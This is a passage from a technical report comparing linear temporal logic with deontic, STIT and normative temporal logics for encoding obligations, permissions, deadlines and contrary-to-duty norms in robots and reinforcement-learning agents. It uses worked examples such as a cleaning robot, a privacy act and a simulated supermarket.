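A designer could define a proposition *mayCollect* as G(mayCollect ↔ (C ∨ consent)). The third section would then be G(D → mayCollect), and an amendment would change only the definition. But LTL still treats *mayCollect* like any other proposition. If someone adds G ¬A to the list by mistake, the company is both "permitted" and forbidden to collect personal information. A consistency test would not detect this, because a company that never collects anything satisfies the whole list.

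The Act ranks full compliance above an excused violation and an excused violation above an unexcused one, but LTL has no symbol for "better", so this ranking is also outside the logic. If only the first formula is on the list of norms, a company that has collected data illegally gains nothing by destroying it. If the list instead contains "fully or weakly compliant", collecting data and destroying it is as good as never collecting it. A designer can restore the ranking by listing the bans and the duty to destroy as separate norms with weights, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, but then the weights express the ranking, not the formulas.

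Governatori seems never to have published a direct answer to the reply. In an undated abstract for a talk, he repeats that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the law, but he does not mention Alechina and colleagues. Writing in 2023, Neufeld says the discussion "has not quite been concluded" and traces it to a disagreement about what it means to represent a norm. Governatori thinks a representation should express the norm as a rule, while Alechina and colleagues think it is enough to specify the behaviour that does not violate the norm. Neufeld places Kasenberg and Scheutz with Alechina and colleagues.

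### Compiling rules into LTL

Neufeld and colleagues examine both ideas in their 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning. They first prove that no LTL operator can stand for "obligatory". Suppose an operator O made O(p) true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation to bring about p. Its negation, ¬O(p), should mean that p is not obligatory. No trace can violate the absence of an obligation, so ¬O(p) should be true of every trace. But then O(p) and ¬O(p) would both be true of any trace that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

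The proof depends on equating truth with compliance for negated formulas as well as for obligations. Someone using LTL for norms can refuse to equate them for negated formulas, but then has to give up negating norms, because ¬G clean means that the rooms are dirty at some step, not that they may be dirty.

For the second idea, Neufeld and colleagues look for a single formula that is true of exactly the traces that violate no norm. If p is obligatory whenever q is true, the formula is G(q → p). For a larger system, with exceptions and priorities among the norms, a program can find it:

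1. A designer writes the norms as rules in *defeasible deontic logic*, which has symbols for obligation and lets some rules override others.
2. The program goes through every possible set of true propositions. For each set, a theorem prover derives what is obligatory in that situation.
3. If something obligatory is not the case, the program marks the situation as bad and adds a formula that says it never occurs.

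The printed formula needs a small correction because it lists only the propositions that are true in a bad situation. For the Act's first section, the bad situation is the one where A is true and C is false, so the program would produce G ¬A, which forbids collection even with a court order. In the proof that the method is correct, each set completely describes a state, so the formula should include the false propositions too. The program would then produce G ¬(A ∧ ¬C).

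This method partly answers Governatori's complaint that people have to do the legal reasoning themselves, because a program now does it. But the program does it in a logic with symbols for obligation, and LTL is used only to pass the results to a planner or a shield. The number of situations the program has to go through also doubles with each proposition, and twenty propositions give over a million. But it has to go through them only once, before training.

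One of their tests has the same structure as the third section of the Privacy Act, in that one permission depends on another. The merchant in their forest game must be environmentally friendly. Under the rules, deforestation is not environmentally friendly and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant may pick up wood if it has none. A later version adds that cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and that the merchant may cut wood whenever it may pick it up. The program turned these rules into two LTL formulas, one against cutting and one against picking up wood while already carrying some. The best route that satisfies them takes wood from only one tree.

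The formula can therefore encode rules that define what counts as what, permissions that create exceptions, and priorities between conflicting norms without representing them separately. Actions are harder to encode because the formula can describe them only as changes of state.

### Norms for after a violation

The method fails for contrary-to-duty norms. The standard example is the "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Neufeld and colleagues consider two ways to put such a pair into a single formula:

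- The formula can require *full compliance*, so that it is true only if nobody violates any norm. They prove that the second norm then makes no difference. Someone who never kills has no occasion to kill gently.
- The formula can require *weak compliance*, so that a violation is acceptable if the person then does what the second norm requires. They prove that, apart from some special cases, the first norm then makes no difference. Anyone may kill, as long as they do it gently.

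Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the data excuses the company, but it is absurd for murder, because murdering gently is less bad but still not acceptable.

They show both failures with a "pacifist" merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas and, if it is in one, must hand its goods to the bandits. Full compliance gives G ¬at_danger, under which the merchant can never leave home. Weak compliance gives:

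G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))

The merchant must have goods when it is in danger and none at the next step. Under this formula, its best route goes through both dangerous areas, including one it could easily have avoided. Another odd result, which the paper does not discuss, is that a merchant with no goods violates the norm as soon as it enters a dangerous area, because it has nothing to hand over.

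These results concern a single formula that is either true or false of a run, so the two norms can still be kept as separate entries on the list. If G ¬kill has weight a and G(kill → gentle) has weight b, one step of gentle killing incurs a penalty of a, one step of cruel killing incurs a + b, and not killing incurs none. That is the right order, and each formula is plain LTL. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner can therefore represent a contrary-to-duty norm that the compiled formula cannot, but only because it goes beyond LTL by allowing violations and adding up their penalties.

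Neufeld and colleagues compared the compiled formulas with a *normative supervisor*, a program that keeps the norms in defeasible deontic logic and consults the theorem prover while the agent is acting. At each step it removes the actions that would violate a norm. If every action would violate one, it allows the least bad. The supervised merchant entered dangerous areas only where it had to and gave up its goods there. However, the prover slows the agent down, and the supervisor checks only for immediate violations, so it cannot steer the merchant away from violations several steps ahead.

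To make the agent plan ahead, Neufeld's dissertation adds a second method, which penalizes the agent during training whenever it breaks a norm. After experiments with simple computer games, Neufeld concludes that both methods are effective but flawed, and that they work best together. The 2022 paper had also proposed training agents on several objectives at once, so that they comply fully when possible and otherwise make amends. Later work on restraining bolts took up this idea.

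*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) puts the exceptions in an answer set program instead, where a solver searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a set of rules. The paper writes norms as constraints that other conditions can switch off. Its main test is Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle about a man called Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. In standard deontic logic, the puzzle implies that Jones ought to tell them he is coming and also ought not to tell them. The contradiction does not arise when other conditions can switch off a constraint.

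## Obligation written with deontic operators

*Standard deontic logic*, in which the puzzle about Jones leads to a contradiction, adds an obligation operator O to propositional logic. The formula O p means "it ought to be that p", and O ¬p means that p is prohibited. Permission, P p, abbreviates ¬O ¬p, so p is permitted if ¬p is not obligatory. Some logicians write F for "forbidden", but in this report F still means "eventually".

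The logic evaluates formulas in *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything that ought to be so is so. O p is true in a world if p is true in all of its ideal worlds, and P p if p is true in at least one of them. If the rooms are dirty now but clean in every ideal world, ¬clean and O clean are both true, whereas ¬clean and G clean would contradict each other.

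Standard deontic logic also requires every world to have at least one ideal world. Whatever is obligatory is therefore permitted, and nothing impossible can be obligatory, because an impossible thing is true in no world. The second result is a weak form of "ought implies can".

The book chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the "standard" in "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, because logicians no longer consider that system the standard. It also notes that the first systems of deontic logic ruled out conflicts between norms, which made them unsuitable for analysing how people reason about norms.

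### How a conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose again that someone on the phone is about to step on broken glass. Let p mean that the robot stays silent and q that it warns them. The social norm gives O p and the moral norm gives O q, but p and q are not possible together. For any r whatsoever, it follows that r is obligatory:

1. If p is true in every ideal world and q is too, then p ∧ q is true in every ideal world. So O(p ∧ q) is true.
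2. No possible world makes p ∧ q true, so "if p ∧ q, then r" is true in every world.
3. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so O r is true.

The robot therefore ought to push the glass into the hallway, and it also ought not to. Logicians call this *normative explosion*. No world satisfies both norms, so the set of ideal worlds is empty, and every statement is true in all members of an empty set. If the logic requires at least one ideal world, the two obligations contradict each other, and everything follows from the contradiction.

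Kasenberg and Scheutz propose to block the explosion with a priority principle. Let O p < O q mean that the obligation to bring about q is the stronger one. The principle is:

(O p ∧ O q ∧ ¬◇(p ∧ q) ∧ O p < O q) → P ¬p

Here ◇ means "it is possible that". If two obligations conflict, the agent may break the weaker one, so the robot may speak. When neither obligation is stronger, the principle does not resolve the conflict, and Kasenberg and Scheutz use numerical weights instead.

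The principle cannot simply be added to standard deontic logic. In that logic, P ¬p is equivalent to ¬O p, but one of the principle's conditions is O p, so every conflict between obligations of unequal strength would produce a contradiction. The principle needs two senses of "ought", one for what each norm demands and another for what the agent must do after comparing them. Kasenberg and Scheutz in effect adopt this distinction by separating an agent's obligations from its "obeyable" norms, the ones it should still follow in a conflict. Their planner finds the obeyable norms by comparing policies and never infers new obligations from old ones, so a conflict cannot make everything obligatory.

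### The order of "ought" and "eventually"

Once O is a symbol, a designer has to decide where to put it:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O F p | It ought to be that p happens at some time |
| F O p | At some time, p will be obligatory |
| O G p | It ought to be that p is always true |
| G O p | At every time, p is obligatory at that time |

Suppose the robot must recharge tonight but may choose when. Then O F docked is true, but F O docked can be false, because if the robot chooses to dock early, there may never be a moment at which it has to be docked.

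The reverse can also happen. Suppose the robot will break a cup tomorrow and will then have a duty to tell its owner. F O tell is true, but O F tell is false, because in the ideal worlds the robot breaks nothing, so it has nothing to tell.

For the duty to clean, O G clean describes the ideal course of events as seen from the start, in which the rooms are never dirty. The first mess rules out that course. G O clean renews the duty at every step, so the robot still ought to have clean rooms at step 4 after a mess at step 3. Kasenberg and Scheutz's list of norms in effect puts a single O in front of each whole formula, so it can express O F p and O G p, but not F O p or G O p.

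Scheutz and Little put the temporal operator first. Besides sorting single actions, their supermarket agent arrives at two general norms:

- F O has(agent, basket)
- F O paid(agent, shopped items)

It can also combine them to keep their order, as F(O has(agent, basket) ∧ F O paid(agent, shopped items)). This means that at some point the shopper must have a basket, and at that point or later they must have paid for the items.

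These formulas do not specify when the duty to pay begins. If a thief walks out with a full basket, F O paid could still be true, because the duty might begin only when the police arrive. Scheutz and Little want their agent to be able to give explanations such as "I had to pay before leaving the store". That sentence expresses a different norm, O(¬leave W paid), which a shopper breaks by leaving without paying.

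### Learning obligations in a supermarket

Scheutz and Little tested their method in a simulated supermarket with 27 kinds of food. Twelve monitors detect violations such as shoplifting, bumping into other shoppers and leaving a cart unattended.

In the first experiment, a demonstrator learned to fetch a shopping basket from anywhere in the store by trial and error over 2,500 episodes of 100 steps each. It received 1,000 points for reaching the basket and lost 1 point per step and 50 per violation. Scheutz and Little then recorded 1,000 of its trips, and the norm learner extracted the obligatory actions from these recordings.

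The store has 437 grid squares, of which 88 are inaccessible or next to the basket. The learner found an obligatory action in 278 of the other 349, or 80%, so it had few choices left to learn. Averaged over 100 repetitions, an agent with these constraints fetched the basket nearly every time from its first episodes, while an agent without them needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Scheutz and Little also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which took about 50 hours on this simple task.

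The comparison favours the constrained agent because it leaves out the 2,500 episodes that the demonstrator needed. This omission would matter less if people supplied the demonstrations. The word "obligatory" is also too strong for most of what the agent learned. With a single demonstrator, an action can count as obligatory merely because it is on that demonstrator's usual route. Scheutz and Little concede that such actions may just be the best ones.

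The second experiment covered a whole shopping trip, for which the demonstrator trained over 75,000 episodes. Early in training, an ordinary agent learning a single shopping list from scratch could commit more than 50 violations in an episode. Scheutz and Little compared two of the demonstrator's trips, which had different shopping lists, and found the places common to both. Their program then searched for facts that changed between one shared place and the next. It inferred that a shopper must at some time have a basket, have food in it, have paid, and be at the exit.

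Two trips are too few to distinguish norms from coincidences. Someone who goes home empty-handed because the milk is sold out has done nothing wrong, but would violate the norm about having food in the basket. Scheutz and Little do not test whether an agent that follows these four norms shops better.

The method also has trouble if actions can fail. An agent that slips into a place no demonstrator visited has no permitted action there, not even standing still. Scheutz and Little suggest that the more general norms, such as having to pay, might help the agent find its way back.

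### A proposition for violations

The logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger tried to define obligation without a special operator, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, mention. In Anderson's version, p is obligatory if it is necessary that a violation occurs whenever p is false. This needs only an extra proposition for "a violation occurs", so a designer can use the idea within LTL. For N2, the safety norm, the formula is:

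G(viol2 ↔ robotDamaged)

The proposition *viol2* is true at exactly the steps where the robot violates N2, so other norms can refer to it. For example, G(viol2 → F≤k ownerInformed) requires the robot to tell its owner within k steps of being damaged. With a proposition for each norm, G((viol1 ∨ viol2 ∨ viol3 ∨ viol4) → F≤k ownerInformed) requires the robot to report every violation, and this formula stays the same if someone later rewrites N2.

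The necessity in Anderson's definition is harder to express in LTL. If a designer lets "p is always obligatory" abbreviate G(¬p → viol) and evaluates it on one trace, the formula is true whenever p is always true on that trace. A robot that happens never to play music would then have an obligation never to play music. Anderson's definition requires a violation to follow from ¬p in every possible course of events, including those where the robot does play music. An LTL formula describes only one course of events, so the designer has to impose the definition of *viol2* on all traces in the model from outside the logic.

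Permission has the same difficulty. On Anderson's account, docking is permitted if it is possible to dock without a violation, but an LTL formula cannot state that another trace exists. A designer can find out whether docking is permitted by having a program search for a trace that satisfies F docked ∧ G ¬viol, but cannot make another norm depend on the answer.

### Forbidden transitions

*On the Logic of Normative Systems*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, introduces Normative Temporal Logic, which can compare different courses of events. This logic builds on CTL, which adds "on all paths" and "on some path" to the temporal operators. A set of norms is a set η of forbidden transitions between states. O_η φ means that φ is true on all paths that contain no forbidden transition, and P_η φ means that φ is true on at least one such path.

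This suits the version of N4 that forbids only interruptions by the robot, because an interruption is a change from one state to the next. Let η contain every transition in which the robot starts talking while the human is talking. The designer can then check whether this rule prevents all overlap, by evaluating:

O_η G ¬(talk(r) ∧ talking(h))

The formula is false, because the human may start talking while the robot is mid-sentence. The logic therefore separates the rule from the designer's intended result. The subscript also allows several sets of norms, so one formula can express that something is obligatory under the hospital's rules and permitted under the owner's.

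*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) requires the norms to leave at least one permitted transition in every state. The duty to clean does not meet this condition if η forbids every transition into a state with dirty rooms, because a mess of two units leaves the rooms dirty at the next step whatever the robot does. The condition prevents normative explosion only by excluding the norms that would cause it.

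Their paper also examines what happens if only some agents comply. In one example, four people at a conference share a printer, two scanners and three computers:

| Person | Needs |
|---|---|
| a | printer and computer |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and computer |
| d | scanner |

Under the rule, anyone who holds everything they need must release it on their next turn, so that everyone repeatedly gets what they need. If only a and b comply, c and d can each keep a scanner forever, and b never gets one. The rule achieves its purpose if c or d also complies. A robot that follows a social norm may achieve little if the people around it ignore the norm. Checking whether compliance by a given group suffices is *co-NP-complete*, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

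### Duties with a deadline

Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, write O_a(p ≤ d) for "agent a must achieve p before d happens". The robot's duty to clean before guests arrive would be O_r(clean ≤ guests). Their definition follows Anderson in using a proposition, Viol(a), that is true when agent a is in violation.

They begin with a simple definition of obligation: in every possible future, if the deadline arrives and the agent has not yet achieved p, then Viol(a) is true at that moment. But if the robot will clean before the deadline in every possible future, the formula is true even if no one gave it that duty, because it never misses the deadline. As in the music example, anything an agent will inevitably do counts as obligatory.

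Their second definition adds the converse, so that the agent is in violation only if it missed the deadline. It also requires that the deadline eventually arrives and that no violation comes before it. Once the agent misses the deadline, the violation lasts forever. Dignum and colleagues admit that this fits badly with letting people make up for a violation.

Dignum and colleagues also ask whether someone fulfils an obligation if the result comes about by accident or through somebody else. For example, one author of a paper has to write the introduction but does not, so a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it. To deal with such cases, they make obligations personal. They write E_a p for "a sees to it that p is true at the next step", and only E_a p fulfils a's obligation.

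The personal version is the wrong choice for cleaning. If the human wipes up their own mess before the guests arrive, the robot is permanently in violation, although the owner has the clean floor they wanted. The personal version is a better choice for an apology, because the robot still owes one even if somebody else has said sorry. The LTL formula for N1 treats cleaning correctly because it refers only to the state of the rooms.

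The same group also published *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004), and Broersen later extended their work on deadlines to a logic of strategies.

### Permissions as exceptions

Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, stay closer to LTL. They wanted to check the records of American blood banks against federal regulations, which contain sentences like these:

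1. Except as specified in sentence 2, every donation must be tested for hepatitis B.
2. You are not required to test donations of source plasma.

One can merge the two sentences into "test every donation that is not source plasma". But the full version of the first sentence has six exceptions, some with exceptions of their own, and a merged rule can become exponentially longer than the original text. Other sentences, such as one requiring a particular kind of test kit, also refer to the first.

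Dinesh and colleagues therefore label each statement as an obligation or a permission and let statements refer to each other. N4, with an exception for emergencies, becomes:

| Label | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1, obligation | talking(h) ∧ ¬by₂(talk(r)) | ¬talk(r) |
| 2, permission | emergency | talk(r) |

Here by₂(talk(r)) means "according to statement 2, the robot may talk". At each step, the program records what the statements with true conditions allow or require, whether or not it happens. In a fire, it records that statement 2 allows the robot to talk, so statement 1 does not apply. The robot may still keep quiet, since nobody can violate a permission.

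On a single trace, this gives the same verdicts as G((talking(h) ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬talk(r)). But when the rules change, a designer can add exceptions to statement 2 without changing statement 1, and another norm can refer to either statement. Governatori's privacy law needs this kind of reference.

Each reference adds computing time, because the program has to check whether one formula follows logically from others. This check is *PSPACE-complete* for formulas with the until operator, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with their length. Dinesh and colleagues found a condition, based on the blood bank regulations, under which faster tests are enough. Their logic cannot express "required to allow" or "allowed to require", which they describe as an open problem in deontic logic.

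### Seeing to it that something happens

STIT logics, named after the phrase "sees to it that", describe what an agent brings about. Time branches into many possible *histories*. At any moment, each action open to an agent leaves some histories possible and rules out the rest. An agent *sees to it that* p if p is true in every history that its action leaves possible. It *deliberately* sees to it that p if p also could have been false.

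For N3, suppose the robot either clears away some glass or leaves it, while the human either walks in or stays out:

| Robot | Human | Nobody is injured | The robot sees to this | It does so deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the glass | walks in | true | true | true |
| Clears the glass | stays out | true | true | true |
| Leaves the glass | stays out | true | false | false |
| Leaves the glass | walks in | false | false | false |
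| There is no glass | walks in | true | true | false |

The LTL formula is true in the third row, where the robot was just lucky. STIT distinguishes luck from protection, so it can express part of the difference between doing and allowing that N3 leaves out.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use John Horty's *dominance act utilitarianism*, a STIT logic. They argue that it takes different formulas to say that a car will change lanes, can change lanes, sees to it that it changes lanes, and ought to change lanes. For example, a car that slides into the next lane on a slippery road changes lanes without seeing to it that it does.

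Horty's logic gives each history a number for how good it is, and derives obligations from these values instead of taking them from a list. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

If only injuries matter, clearing the glass dominates leaving it, so the robot ought to see to it that nobody is injured. But suppose clearing the glass also damages the robot. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, the penalty for clearing is always 200, while the penalty for leaving the glass is 40,000 if the human walks in and zero if they stay out. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the robot has no obligation to prevent the injury. Any damage, however slight, would have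 the same result, because dominance doesn't depend on how likely the human is to walk in.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the logic to formalize part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars. The rules oblige a car to avoid aggressive driving but permit it to drive assertively. They showed that the rules, as formalized, allow a car to facilitate an accident, so the proposal needs more work. They also wrote what they describe as the first model checker for this logic, which calculates whether a car has a given obligation, and ran it on a controller for highway driving.

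Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic in which obligations can change over time. If you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and do not go today, then tomorrow you ought to go. They prove when such a remaining duty carries over to the next moment.

### Obligations that actions create

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine the operators X and U with [a], read "agent a sees to it that", and O_a, read "agent a ought". They prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas and that a program can always decide whether a formula is valid.

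Their logic can express a legal *power*, which is the ability to change what people are obliged to do. An example is the owner's power to waive N2. In their notation, with o for the owner and r for the robot, this power is:

◇[o] X ¬O_r [r] ¬robotDamaged

The owner can see to it that, at the next step, the robot has no obligation to see to it that it is undamaged. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach, the owner would have to delete N2 from the list, and no formula on the list can describe that deletion.

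Rong and Ding write an undated promise as F O_a [a] p, with the temporal operator first. This means that a time will come when the person must act, but leaves open whether they have any duty now. O_a F p would bind them from the start, though without a deadline.

Another of their examples has a smaller problem with the order of symbols. A borrower must pay interest until they repay the loan, and the formula is U(q, O_a [a] p). If q means that the borrower has repaid the loan and p means that they pay interest, the formula should be U(O_a [a] p, q), because the paper defines U with the condition that ends the period in second place.

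*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) describes how ordinary actions create duties. The *situation calculus* is a logic in which each situation is the result of a sequence of actions. In the paper's example, whoever unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again, and this obligation persists through later actions until something explicitly ends it. The designer therefore need not list all the actions that leave the obligation unchanged.

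The example also depends on the order of operators. In the formula from Kalala and colleagues, it is obligatory that the door is locked after it is unlocked. If this duty applied to the present, it would be violated as soon as it began. They explain it as a duty to have the door locked in some later situation, which is O F locked. Their formula has no symbol for "later", so this reading depends on which situations count as ideal.

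### Learning under a deontic constraint

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* represents an agent's mission as a reward and its norms separately, as a formula in a STIT logic that limits how the agent may pursue the mission. In one example, a care robot earns more reward if it quickly reminds a person to take their medicine, helps them shower and makes their breakfast. The norms are that breakfast usually comes after the shower, that medicine comes after breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over their coffee.

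This logic ranks actions by their expected value instead of by dominance, which solves the problem with the glass. If the human walks in with probability 0.125, leaving the glass has an expected loss of 5,000, while clearing it has a loss of 200. Clearing is the only optimal action, so the robot ought to prevent the injury. The formulas can also contain probabilities, so a version of N3 could require that, with probability at least 0.999, nobody is injured in the next 1,000 steps.

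The algorithm improves the agent's policy step by step, keeping it within the constraint. It ends at a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might do better. The paper tests the algorithm on small examples and leaves conflicts between norms to future work.

### Implicit and explicit obligation compared

| | A list of LTL formulas | Deontic operators |
|---|---|---|
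| Permission | No norm on the list forbids the act | P p, which other norms can mention |
| Norms for after a violation | Separate formulas with penalties | Conditional obligations or operators for repair |
| Who brought it about | Propositions about actions, such as harms(r, x) | "Sees to it that" |
| Explanation | "I broke N4 to keep N3" | Also "I was allowed to" and "You released me from it" |
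| Computation | Whether a list is consistent is PSPACE-complete | Often harder, depending on the logic |
| Tools | Established model checkers and planners | Mostly research prototypes |

The problem of contrary-to-duty norms remains after adding O, since Chisholm's puzzle arises in standard deontic logic. Most solutions use a conditional operator O(q / p), which means that q is true in the best worlds where p is true. "If you kill, kill gently" concerns only the worlds where someone kills, so it is compatible with a ban on killing. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider) adds time limits for each norm and an operator for making amends. A list of LTL formulas with penalties gives the same order of preference in the murder case, so the conditional operator matters less for a planner than for a program that has to reason about the norms.

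Deontic operators also help less with explanation than they seem to. Scheutz and Little's objection that agents need norms they can cite applies to agents trained only on rewards, not to agents with LTL formulas. The robot that answered questions in English about its norms had no deontic operators. The operators do help when someone asks whether a robot was allowed to do something, or why a duty no longer applied.

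These logics differ widely in how much computation they require. Rong and Ding cite a proof that, for a temporal STIT logic close to theirs, deciding whether a formula can be true is *2-EXPTIME-complete*, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Normative Temporal Logic is closer to CTL, where checking a formula against a given model takes only polynomial time.

The best argument for leaving obligation implicit is that the deontic operators are often eliminated before the machine acts. Dignum and colleagues translate their deadlines into CTL. The algorithm for constrained learning works on the temporal formula inside the obligation, and the proof that it works does not use the STIT part of the logic. The planner does not need O if a designer has already decided which norms apply and none of them mentions another, as is the case for all four of the cleaning robot's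 norms.

The best argument for writing obligation with deontic operators is that somebody has to make those decisions, and a plain list of formulas doesn't record them. Suppose the owner waives N2 for an afternoon, a hospital permits its staff to override N4, and a visitor asks whether the robot protected them or was only lucky. If the formulas include deontic operators, a program can work out which duties remain and answer the visitor. Otherwise, a person has to rewrite the formulas each time, and nothing in the logic would reveal a mistake.
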